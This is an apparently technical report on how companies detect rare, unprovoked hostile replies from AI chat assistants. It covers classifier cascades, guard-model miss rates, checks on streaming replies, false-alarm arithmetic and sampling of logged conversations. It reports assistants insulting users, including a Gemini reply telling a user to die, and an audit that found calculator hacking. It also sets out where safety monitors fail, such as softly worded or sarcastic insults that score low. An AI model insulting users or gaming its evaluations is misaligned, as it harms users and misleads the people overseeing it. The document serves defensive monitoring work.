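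### A cheap check before a costly one

The fourth design is a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute checks every reply and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. Because the first classifier only passes replies on, it can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone.

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades. In the earlier one, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger classifier. The larger one used about three times as much compute per exchange, but the small one still accounted for 77% of the total because it screened every exchange. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removed most of that compute. In the final system, when the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two raw scores,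 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
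| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 0.050% figure comes from a December 2025 trial in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. The probe forwarded 5.5% of that traffic. The final system used about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier.

The low refusal rate may not carry over to a hostility classifier. Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most conversations never come near. Everyday conversations often include quarrels, angry drafts and villains, so a hostility classifier would probably flag more harmless text for the same recall. A cascade also misses any hostile reply that the probe scores too low to send to the better classifier.

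### Finding examples of something rare

Three of these designs need training examples, and hostile replies are hard to find. Markov and colleagues faced the same problem in 2022 with traffic to OpenAI's models. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Public collections of abusive comments helped little, because they consist largely of short posts from sites like Twitter and Wikipedia.

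They turned to active learning, an older technique in which the current version of a classifier helps to choose which examples people should label next. Applied to production traffic, it worked in rounds:

1. The current classifier scored a large random sample of production text, after the researchers had masked personal information.
2. The system selected a small part of it for labelling. Some texts came at random, some because they scored above a threshold, and some because they scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
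3. People labelled the selected texts, and the researchers trained a new classifier with them.

One active learning experiment began with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, each of which scored 500,000 production texts and selected about 2,000. Harassment made up 6.41% of the texts chosen by active learning, compared with 0.55% of a random selection, or about 128 examples per 2,000 texts instead of 11. The relative gain was largest for threatening hate, which rose from 0.03% to 0.67%.

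For the rarest kinds, the researchers had GPT-3 write examples, which people then labelled. A template for self-harm specified the narrator, the type of text and a word that had to appear. It banned the phrase "self-harm" so that the classifier could not just learn to look for it. The classifier got worse when the researchers added a large amount of synthetic text with assumed labels instead of human ones.

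Harassment remained difficult for OpenAI's classifier to detect. On production text, the classifier's average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect, was 0.258 for harassment when OpenAI trained it on public data. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production texts raised this to 0.453. The same additions raised the score for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.621. OpenAI left harassment out when it released the classifier to developers because that category still needed work.

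Active learning would help less with unprovoked hostility. If one reply in a million is hostile, 500,000 production texts contain an average of 0.5 hostile replies. The selection also favours texts that the current classifier scores as likely hostile or borderline. A polite-sounding insult that scores 0.02 can enter the training data only through the random part of the selection, which will almost never include it. A company could train the classifier on synthetic insults, but the insults a language model writes on request may differ from those it writes unasked.

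### What current guard models miss

Waibl and colleagues ran 23 systems on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies, each paired with a user's request. They also ran 24 systems on user messages alone, some of which contain hate speech. The table gives false-negative rates for seven systems. General models such as GPT-5.2 had no threshold to adjust because the researchers asked them for a plain yes or no. Qwen3Guard ran in its strict setting.

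| | All harmful replies | Self-harm replies | Physical-harm replies | Hate speech in user messages | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 4.2% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.6% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 9.8% | 12.8% | 3.4% | 28.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 17.7% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 57.8% | 2.7% |
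| OpenAI omni-moderation | 30.1% | 16.0% | 7.0% | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.0% | 64.0% | 43.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

The low figures for replies don't measure how many hostile replies these systems would miss. The set of replies has no category for harassment or threats, and its self-harm and physical-harm replies mostly give instructions, such as which dose of a medicine is dangerous or how to injure someone's ear. All the replies are synthetic, and each category contains only 100, so a 9% miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 16%.

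The user messages in the hate-speech column are probably the closest to the Gemini message. They are mostly statements that demean people, not requests for information, and all seven systems missed at least 15% of them. Filters that recognise dangerous instructions well can evidently be much worse at recognising contempt. GPT-5.2, for example, missed only 1% of the messages about weapons of mass destruction but more than a third of the hate speech.

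*Poly-Guard* tested guard models on text that breaks the rules of social-media platforms, including rules against harassment. On the part covering messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X, Llama Guard 4 missed 45% of the violations, OpenAI's omni-moderation 85%, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, 15%. But judging by WildGuard's F1 score, roughly three in ten of its flags were wrong. Newer versions do not necessarily handle abuse better. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the average F1 score on Instagram's rules rose from 0.29 to 0.61, but the gains for harassment were small or inconsistent.

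Test results differ partly because definitions of harm differ. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models' classifications of the same sentences, on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard reached only 0.30. Meta derived Llama Guard's categories from its own usage policy, with much weight on privacy and intellectual property. A model may miss a sentence because the sentence falls outside the definition of harm the model was built for.

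The threshold makes an even bigger difference. Most benchmarks report recall at whatever false-positive rate the system has, but a company that checks every reply can tolerate very few false alarms. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) adjusted the thresholds of two guards so that each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. At that setting, a small classifier caught 44.8% of the harmful text, and a guard that writes out its reasoning before deciding caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard may do worse here because a model that reasons first tends to give scores near 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. Reasoning brought no clear advantage in ordinary tests either. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that only outputs a label averaged 77.3 at judging replies, compared with 76.6 for a larger one that reasons.

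### Why a hostile reply might get a low score

None of these tests includes unprovoked insults from real assistants, so a classifier's recall on such insults has to be estimated from its results on other kinds of text. There are reasons to expect lower recall on the insults, mostly to do with the words that a classifier relies on.

Markov and colleagues examined which words affected their classifier's score by deleting parts of each flagged text until the score dropped. The texts averaged 722 characters, and about 16 characters were enough to keep the score high. In 97% of cases, the remaining words were unsafe. A classifier like this will do well with obscenities and explicit threats. It has much less evidence to score in Yuanbao's "Can't you debug it yourself?", which contains no offensive word and could come from a kind teacher.

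Guard models are known to be weaker at catching harmful requests that are softly worded. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness. At the softest level, the assistant answered 340 of them, and the guards caught between 4% (Llama Guard 3) and 55% (gpt-oss-safeguard) of those 340. Every guard did better on requests that the assistant refused anyway. If replies follow the same pattern, a filter will be best at catching the insults that the assistant's training already prevents. The pattern may not hold for replies, however, since the Gemini message was very blunt and still got past the training.

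Sarcasm removes even the subtle cues that a classifier could detect. Chen and colleagues collected about 4,100 interactions that Weibo users had submitted to a group called the Robert Victims Alliance. They scored the bot's replies with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and also read low-scoring ones by hand in case a neutral tone masked hostility. They concluded that neutral or polite language sometimes did. Because the group attracts people who have hostile replies to report, the sample can't be used to estimate how common this is.

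Fiction and quotation cause false alarms. Under OpenAI's 2022 definitions, "I will kill you" counts as violence, though Markov and colleagues acknowledge that it may be fine in a story. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list to search users' messages for insults and threats. A rule that excluded certain matches in long messages, where people often paste books, fiction or code, removed a quarter of the flags for both insults and threats. Words for groups that are often targets of abuse also cause false alarms. An early version of Google's Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to comments that merely mentioned some of these groups. Each source of false alarms gives the company a reason to raise its threshold, which lets more subtle insults through.

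Performance in other languages varies widely between models. Waibl and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-5.2 caught 88.8% of them, compared with 89.5% on the main set of user messages. Mistral Large 3 caught 66.4%, compared with 90.4% on the main set. The two sets are not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 24-point gap. Requests for dangerous information also keep their meaning fairly well in translation, whereas an insult can depend on an idiom or a level of politeness that has no equivalent in English.

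Synthetic tests can also inflate a classifier's score. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful user messages, but the result was suspect because another Mistral model had written some of them. After the researchers had a different model paraphrase the synthetic messages, the small Mistral model caught 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

### Half a million false alarms a day

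Suppose an assistant sends 1 billion replies a day and one in a million is hostile. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a figure borrowed from the share of traffic that Anthropic's cascade flagged. Of the 1,000 hostile replies, it catches 900 and misses 100. It also flags 0.05% of nearly a billion harmless replies, which is about 500,000. Precision is then

900 / (900 + 500,000) ≈ 0.18%,

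or one hostile reply in every 557 that it flags.

These assumptions are generous. The best guards in the table had no false alarms, but they were tested on only 300 harmless replies, so their true rate could be as high as 1.3%, or 13 million false alarms a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a company would need to test about 6,000 harmless replies and get no false alarms. Those would also have to be ordinary replies from real traffic, including fiction and quarrels, whereas BELLS-O uses only clearly harmless ones.

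A better classifier might not solve the problem, because many of its flags would be correct under a broader definition. In the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4's harassment rate was 63.4 per 100,000 replies. At a billion replies a day, a classifier that detected harassment perfectly would flag 634,000 of them. If 1,000 of those were unprovoked, its precision for hostile replies would be 0.16%, slightly worse than in the example. To be more precise, the classifier has to judge whether the user wanted the text.

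How low the threshold can go depends on what each additional catch costs. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 90% to 95% and doubles the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The company then stops 50 more hostile replies a day and flags 500,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each additional catch. In general, the number of additional false alarms per additional catch is

(increase in false-positive rate) / (increase in recall × π),

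where π is again the share of replies that are hostile. With π at one in a million, even a tiny increase in the false-positive rate becomes an enormous number.

Whether 10,000 false alarms for each hostile reply caught is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged reply. If the system silently writes a new one, a false alarm only delays the user briefly, and many people would accept 10,000 short delays to spare someone a message telling them to die. If the user sees a canned refusal instead, the harm is greater but perhaps still tolerable. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who receives 20 replies a day would lose a harmless one about every 100 days. Human review is not feasible at this scale, because 500,000 flags at a minute each would occupy more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million for half of the flags to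 be genuine.

The same trade-off looks different to a small operator. In July 2024, the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about its services, had to choose an output filter before a pilot. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, says testers had found problems that the team doubted it could fix by rewriting the assistant's instructions. Calling a language model separately for each rule would be transparent and flexible but slow and expensive. A fine-tuned model could be accurate but would need a large training set. The team instead chose a single call to GPT-4o after each answer, with all the rules in one prompt. This was cheaper and faster and had done well in tests, though the complex prompt could itself cause failures. The pilot's deadline also influenced the choice.

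The team worried most about false alarms, which would restrict what the assistant could do, and accepted missed detections in a closed pilot. That priority was reasonable for unprovoked hostility. In 100,000 answers, a failure that occurs once in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing, while a false-positive rate of 0.05% would block about 50 good answers.

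## Checking a reply while it is being written

Chat assistants display a reply while they are still writing it, so people start reading before the complete reply can be checked. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for a company whose classifier needs the whole reply. The company can hold back every reply until the check is done, or show the text immediately and withdraw it if the check fails. Newer systems check the reply as it is being written, releasing it in chunks or scoring every token.

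### Four ways to time the check

Suppose an assistant writes a reply of 160 tokens at 40 tokens per second. If the company holds the full reply until a classifier has checked it, the user looks at an empty screen for four seconds while the reply is written, then waits a little longer for the check. The user never sees a hostile reply that the classifier catches, but every reply is delayed, and longer replies are delayed more.

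Releasing the reply in checked chunks removes most of the wait. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits replies at punctuation into chunks of about ten tokens. A guard model checks each chunk, together with everything before it, while the assistant writes the next one. At 40 tokens per second, the first words appear after about 0.3 seconds, and the reply finishes only 36 milliseconds later than it would without checks. If the assistant stopped after each chunk to wait for the result, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. These figures come from a simulation based on measured timings, not from a live service.

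Even a check that makes no mistakes can let the start of a harmful passage through. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that looks for fixed combinations of words and withholds the chunk that completes one. In the paper's example, the fourth chunk completes the combination, but the user has already received the first three.

A guard that scores every token can stop a reply mid-sentence, but it can also slow the reply down. *AERIC* (2026) reports that the streaming version of Qwen3Guard made a small assistant take 79% longer to write its replies. Two whole-reply guards, rerun as the text grew, added 159% and 217%. A probe that used the assistant's own activations added 2.3%. The Qwen guard was half the size of the assistant, so the relative delay would probably be smaller for a large commercial model.

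Showing the reply and withdrawing it afterwards adds no delay, and the classifier can judge the complete text. How much the user has read by then depends on the length of the reply. People read about four words a second, while the assistant in this example writes about 30. If the whole reply is a 60-word insult, the assistant finishes it in two seconds, and the user has read perhaps eight words. If the same insult opens a 400-word reply, the user has about 13 seconds and can read nearly all of the insult. The user may also notice a short phrase like "Please die" sooner, and a spoken reply cannot be withdrawn.

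| | Added delay | Hostile text the user may have seen | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the full reply | Whole writing time, here 4 seconds | None, if the check catches it | The classifier's ordinary misses and false alarms |
| Release checked chunks | About 0.3 seconds before the first words | Earlier chunks that passed | Misjudging an unfinished thought |
| Score every token | 2% to 79% more writing time in one test | A few words to a sentence or more | A false alarm over one odd word |
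| Show, then withdraw | None | All of it | A correct verdict that comes too late |

### A hostile passage of 60 words

The Gemini message was about 60 words long and ended with "Please die. Please." Suppose an assistant writes a hostile passage of that length, a guard checks the reply after every 20 words, and the passage begins just after a check. The number of hostile words on the screen when the guard fires is then as follows.

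| First check to fire | Text appears as the assistant writes it | Each chunk appears only after passing |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 hostile words | 20 | 0 |
| After 40 | 40 | 20 |
| After 60 | 60 | 40 |
| None | 60 | 60 |

Holding each chunk until it passes its check keeps the user from seeing 20 hostile words whenever a check flags the reply. In the Gemini case, this would have blocked "Please die" even if only the last check had flagged the reply.

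Suppose the first check catches half of such passages, the second another 30% and the third another 10%. Users then see an average of 34 hostile words if text appears as the assistant writes it, and 16 if the system holds each chunk. If the company held the full reply and caught the same 90%, the average would be 6. The result is worse if the passage begins in the middle of a chunk, because the first check then covers ten harmless words followed by ten hostile ones and is more likely to let them through.

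When a check fires, the system can go back and have the assistant try again instead of cutting the reply off. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, with a system that keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer and allows up to five retries. On a test of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe replies from a small model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The average wait was 70 additional tokens, or a little under two seconds at 40 tokens per second.

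### Teaching a guard where the harm begins

Researchers who train a token-level guard usually have labels only for whole texts, as with Anthropic's probe, so they need a way to work out which tokens are harmful.

Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. This method is crude because it can mark innocent words as harmful. Even so, a monitor trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 97.9, compared with 92.8 for one trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini, which had looked for the fewest words it could delete to make the reply harmless.

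The monitor learns to score individual tokens and to judge the complete reply at the same time. An additional part of the training discourages contradictions between the two. If r is the score for the whole reply and t is the highest score of any token in it, training pushes this quantity towards 1:

1 − r + r × t.

This value is low only when the reply scores as harmful but none of its tokens do. If the reply score r is 0.9 and the token score t is 0.1, the value is 0.19, and raising t to 0.9 brings it up to 0.91. As a result, the token scores come to partly reflect how harmful replies usually continue. After training, the researchers remove the whole-reply scorer and keep the token scorer.

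The monitor stops a reply after counting a set number of harmful tokens (four in the main results). Raising the number from one to ten increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The largest version caught 97.2% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a reply's tokens, or roughly 75 words, since the harmful replies in this collection average about 416 words. A short, openly abusive reply should trigger it sooner.

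These results may not carry over to unprovoked hostility. Of the 12,837 harmful replies in the collection, only 160 answered a harmless prompt.

Zhao and colleagues labelled tokens for Qwen3Guard's streaming version in a different way. They cut each harmful reply off at successive tokens and had several models continue it from there. They placed the start of the harm at the first token where two conditions held:

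- at least 85% of the continuations were harmful or borderline
- a large language model, shown only the text so far, judged it already unsafe

The second condition is necessary because some models will continue a dangerous topic harmfully from almost any beginning. In training, all tokens from that point on count as harmful. In use, the guard flags a reply only after two harmful tokens in a row, so that a single odd token cannot stop the reply.

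The version that checks replies as they are written had an F1 score about two points lower than the version that reads whole replies. In about 86% of 813 harmful replies, it raised its first flag within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first harmful one. It was slower when the assistant's reasoning came before the answer, detecting the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

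Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) retested the guard on the same 813 replies for *Predict, Don't React*. In its strict setting, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 89.9% by the end of the marked sentence and 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%. Their own guard predicts how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be, so it can flag a reply before harmful text appears. It learned to do this from the average harm score of 16 sampled continuations. It flagged 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence and missed 4.9%.

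In 91% of the test replies, the harm began in the first sentence, so both guards may do worse on an insult that comes late in a useful answer. Forecasting is also unlikely to help much with unprovoked hostility. A half-finished answer about caring for the elderly will nearly always continue harmlessly, so a good forecaster should rate it as safe. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, so the guard could not learn how a harmless question can lead to abuse.

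Subtle harm is also difficult to detect early. *AERIC* reports that, on dialogues in which the harm often depends on context, Qwen3Guard's streaming version gave an unsafe reply a higher score than a safe one about 68% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and for the best new monitor in the study the figure was 72%.

### Why repeated checks cause more false alarms

Every additional check on a harmless reply is another chance to flag it by mistake. If a single check has a false-positive rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m checks is

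1 − (1 − f)^m.

If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, checking a reply 16 times while it is being written raises the rate to about 0.8% per reply. At a billion replies a day, that is about 8 million false alarms, compared with 500,000 from a single check per reply.

In practice, successive checks cover much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so the increase is smaller. But unfinished text can look worse than the finished reply. A villain's threat may appear several words before it is clear that the threat is part of a story.

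Li and colleagues measured the combined effect by taking classifiers trained on whole replies and running them on replies as they were being written. The table shows the share of harmless replies that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Model size (parameters) | One check of the whole reply | Same type of classifier, repeated on growing text | Monitor trained for unfinished text |
|---|---|---|---|
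| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

The repeated checks were this inaccurate even though the researchers chose the best threshold and number of harmful tokens for each model. Training on unfinished text removed nearly all of the additional false alarms.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern on five test sets. The whole-reply version of Qwen3Guard flagged an average of 18.5% of safe replies at some point while they were being written, versus 9.3% for the streaming version and 7.4% for their own guard. The test sets contain many risky or risky-sounding prompts, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. But even if their guard's rate were one-hundredth of 7.4%, it would still be above 0.05%.

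Anyone comparing guards needs to know whether a false-positive rate applies to a single check or a whole reply. Studies of streaming guards, such as *NExT-Guard* (2026), often count a reply as flagged if the guard fires at any point, so the resulting rates already include the effect of repeated checks. A company that knows only the rate for a single check could divide its target for the whole reply by the number of checks. A target of 0.05% over 16 checks would allow a rate of about 0.003% per check. But the errors overlap, so this method sets the threshold higher than necessary and the guard misses more hostile replies.

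### Setting the alarm for the whole reply

A better method is to count false alarms per reply from the start. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold, so whether a reply sets it off depends only on its worst score. To choose the threshold, they run the monitor on a sample of n harmless replies. They then make it as sensitive as possible while keeping

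(a + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where a is the number of replies in the sample that set off an alarm and ε is the highest false-alarm rate the company will accept. With 999 harmless replies and a limit of 1%, the monitor may flag at most nine. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next reply will score worse than any in the sample.

If new replies come from the same source as the sample, the false-alarm rate will be at most ε on average over all the samples the company could have drawn, though it could be higher for any one sample. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but it makes the monitor less sensitive and usually needs more examples.

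The researchers tested both versions on two collections of harmful text. The first was Li and colleagues' collection of single replies, scored by their 1.5-billion-parameter monitor. The second was a set of conversations in which people were hired to try to make an Anthropic model misbehave. Llama Guard scored these conversations after each turn, so an alarm could only come once a reply was complete. False alarms stayed within the chosen limit in both tests. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful replies in the first collection, but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in the second.

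Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly each monitor's scores separated harmful replies from harmless ones. Li and colleagues had trained their monitor on the same collection to detect harm token by token, so its scores for the two were clearly different. Llama Guard had no such training. When the scores of harmful and harmless text overlap, any threshold that limits false alarms will miss some harmful text.

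The two collections also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the scores were the cause. An experiment with maths problems gives clearer evidence because the researchers changed only the source of the scores. With about 30% false alarms, a model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. The writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to measure, caught about half.

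Applying the method to a large assistant would require a much lower false-alarm rate than in the maths experiment, where the limits ranged from 5% to 50%. For a limit of 0.05%, the formula requires at least 1,999 harmless replies, none of which may set off an alarm. A company can easily collect that many, but it must collect new ones whenever a new model or system prompt changes the kind of replies the assistant writes. The limit also applies only to traffic as a whole, so people who write crime fiction could see far more false alarms than everyone else.

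The same method can limit the share of harmful replies that the monitor misses, but Schirmer and colleagues tested this only on maths problems, where a low miss rate came with many false alarms. The company would need at least nine examples of harmful replies for the formula to keep misses below 10%, and at least 99 to keep them below 1%. For the guarantee to cover unprovoked hostility, these examples would have to be real hostile replies from the assistant's own traffic.

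## Reviewing logged conversations after the fact

A company that needs real hostile replies from its own traffic, or wants to know how many its filter missed, has to look in stored conversations. It can sample them to estimate how often a known failure happens, or to find failures that nobody has thought to look for. An estimate requires knowing each reply's chance of being selected, while a search for new failures can start anywhere that looks promising.

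Reviewers can also read the user's next message, which doesn't exist yet when a filter checks the reply. One Gemini user answered the abuse with "But I don't want to". A message like that, soon after an ordinary homework question, is a good reason to check the chatbot's reply just before it.

### From stored conversations to a rate

Reviewers first choose which conversations to read, and their sample can miss short-lived failures that fall outside the period it covers. To check their forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues randomly sampled conversations from a two-week period that began seven days after the release. Grok's faulty update was live for 16 hours, and a similar fault in GPT-5.4's first week would not have appeared in the sample.

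The number of conversations sampled also matters. A company could review 10,000 replies by taking one from each of 10,000 conversations, or 50 from each of 200. If hostility is concentrated in a few conversations, the second sample is much less likely to include one of them because it covers only 200 conversations.

Next, software removes account identifiers and other personal information, and an LLM grader labels the replies. In the OpenAI study, the grader labelled only the last assistant message in each sampled conversation.

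People then check part of the grader's work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. The grader reads a policy of about 3,000 tokens and returns a label, a short reason and its confidence. Pinterest starts using a new measurement only if the grader's results are close enough to the majority vote of three human labels. After that, people keep checking a random part of each day's sample. Labelling with a language model took about one-fifteenth of the time human review did and cost less than a tenth as much.

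The last step is to calculate the rate and its uncertainty. If k of n randomly chosen replies are harmful, the estimated rate is k/n, and for rare events the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √k / n.

GPT-5.4's harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 corresponds to about 444 replies in a sample of 700,000. The margin of error is then about 6 per 100,000, which gives an interval of 57 to 69. This margin covers only random sampling error. The grader's mistakes are a separate and possibly much larger source of error.

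### What a clean sample can rule out

Unprovoked hostility is so rare that most samples of logged conversations will contain no cases. The estimated rate is then zero, which shouldn't be taken as the true rate. It is more useful to estimate how high the true rate could be.

If a share p of all replies is hostile, the chance that n randomly chosen replies are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

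(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Suppose a company reviews a random sample of 10,000 replies that its filter did not flag and finds none that are hostile. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of hostile replies is then about 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 hostile replies among 1 billion unflagged ones. The company therefore can't tell from this sample whether the filter catches every hostile reply or hardly any.

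When Meta's samples from Facebook and Instagram contain too few violations to estimate their frequency, it reports only an upper limit. Its example is 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda. For a chatbot that sends a billion replies a day, the same limit would allow up to 400,000 hostile replies a day.

In the earlier example of an assistant that sends 1 billion replies a day, the filter missed 100 hostile replies. To show that the number was no higher than 100, the company would need to review 30 million replies and find none hostile, because a sample that large would contain about three hostile replies if the number really were 100. That is too many replies for people to read, but a language model could review them for about $28,500 at the price that Waibl and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a person could check the resulting 3,000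 flags in about 50 hours.

The remaining source of error is the grader, which can miss hostile replies. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the rule of three to drug trials with no reported side effects, and advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to the grader. If it recognises only a share r of hostile replies, the upper limit becomes 3/(r × n).

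*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language-model judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions in a live product had a recall of about 0.2, measured over types of failure rather than individual replies. If a judge's recall for hostile replies were also 0.2, it could review 10,000 replies and flag none even if 1.5 million in every billion were hostile. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

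### Searching just below the threshold

Reviewing a random sample wastes nearly all of the effort on replies nobody would suspect. But the filter has already scored every reply, and a hostile reply it missed may well have scored just under the threshold.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 missed replies are among the 1 million with scores just below the threshold. If the company reviews a random sample of 50,000 from that million, it will find about four of them. A random sample of 50,000 from all traffic would contain 0.005 on average, or one hostile reply in every 200 samples, so sampling just below the threshold finds 800 times as many.

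The four cases are useful as examples for retraining, but they also give an estimate once the company corrects for the way it chose them. Each reply in the band had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each hostile reply found stands for 20, and the estimate for the band is 4 × 20 = 80. In general, the estimated number of hostile replies is

Σ hᵢ / cᵢ,

where hᵢ is 1 if reviewed reply i is hostile and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its chance of selection. The result is still rough. With four cases found, the 95% interval for the band runs from about 22 to 205.

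Pinterest applies the same idea without a sharp boundary. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight of

views × (score + ε),

and the chance of selection is proportional to the weight. The score comes from Pinterest's safety models and ε is a small constant. (A chatbot reply usually has one reader, so the number of views would drop out.) Over a year of daily use, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as weighting by views alone. The score affects only which items the grader reads, so a worse score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, severe deterioration of the score widened the interval by 63% and hardly moved the average.

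Favouring high scores too strongly when sampling widens the interval. In another simulation, sampling in proportion to the score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the result.

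The main difficulty with hostile replies is that some receive low scores. In the example, 20 of the missed replies lie outside the band, among 999 million that the filter scored as harmless. "Can't you debug it yourself?" could easily be one of them. If the company reviews only the band, its estimate omits these 20 replies. Pinterest's constant ε prevents this in principle by giving every item some chance of selection.

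In practice, a small chance of review does little to help estimate something this rare. If the company also reviews 10,000 random replies from outside the band, it has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding one of the 20. If it finds one, that reply would stand for 99,900 others, and the estimate would jump to around 100,000. Otherwise, the estimate for this part of the traffic would be zero. The estimates would average out to the correct 20 over many repetitions, but each one would be far from it.

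A company can find more of the hostile replies its filter misses by searching with a different signal from the one the filter uses, such as an LLM grader's verdict or the user's next message. OpenAI's research blog describes a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. Meta samples more heavily from the parts of its platforms where violations are more common. A chatbot company might similarly sample more from very long conversations or those in which the user rejected several answers, as the man in Xi'an did.

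### Failures that nobody has named yet

Finding unknown failures has its own detection limit, which Williams and colleagues worked out before they looked at GPT-5.4's production data. They predicted that no type of misbehaviour outside the categories they already track would occur above a certain rate. They set that rate so that their audit would be very unlikely to miss anything more common.

They assumed that the audit finds any new type that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. They also assumed that there are at most 10 new types, and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them. Dividing this risk equally leaves 0.5% for each type. The limit is therefore the lowest rate θ for which

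P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N replies) ≤ 0.005.

For rare events, this probability depends almost entirely on the average number of occurrences, N × θ. With an average of 10, chance would produce fewer than 10 occurrences nearly half the time. An average of 15.7 reduces the risk to 5%, and an average of 20 reduces it to 0.5%. With N at about 700,000,

θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%,

or one reply in 35,000. That is nearly seven times the limit from the rule of three, because the audit needs 10 occurrences instead of one and has to cover 10 possible types.

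The audit found no new type of failure in GPT-5.4's traffic. But at a billion replies a day, a failure with a rate just under the limit would occur more than 28,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in a million replies would appear 0.7 times in the sample on average, so even a perfect audit would often miss it because the sample contained no examples.

The calculation also assumes that the audit catches every type that occurs 10 or more times. The researchers describe their evidence for this as limited. It consists of a single case, in which an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment found calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior they already knew about. If the audit had only a one-in-five chance of noticing each occurrence and still needed to notice 10, the limit would rise to about one reply in 7,000.

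This audit could miss unprovoked hostility even if it were common enough, because it falls under harassment, which OpenAI already tracks, rather than being a new type. An increase would appear only as a change in the harassment rate. If unprovoked hostility became ten times as common, rising from one reply in a million to one in 100,000, the harassment rate would go from 63.4 to 64.3 per 100,000, well within the margin of 6. OpenAI would have to count unprovoked hostility separately to notice the increase.

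### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

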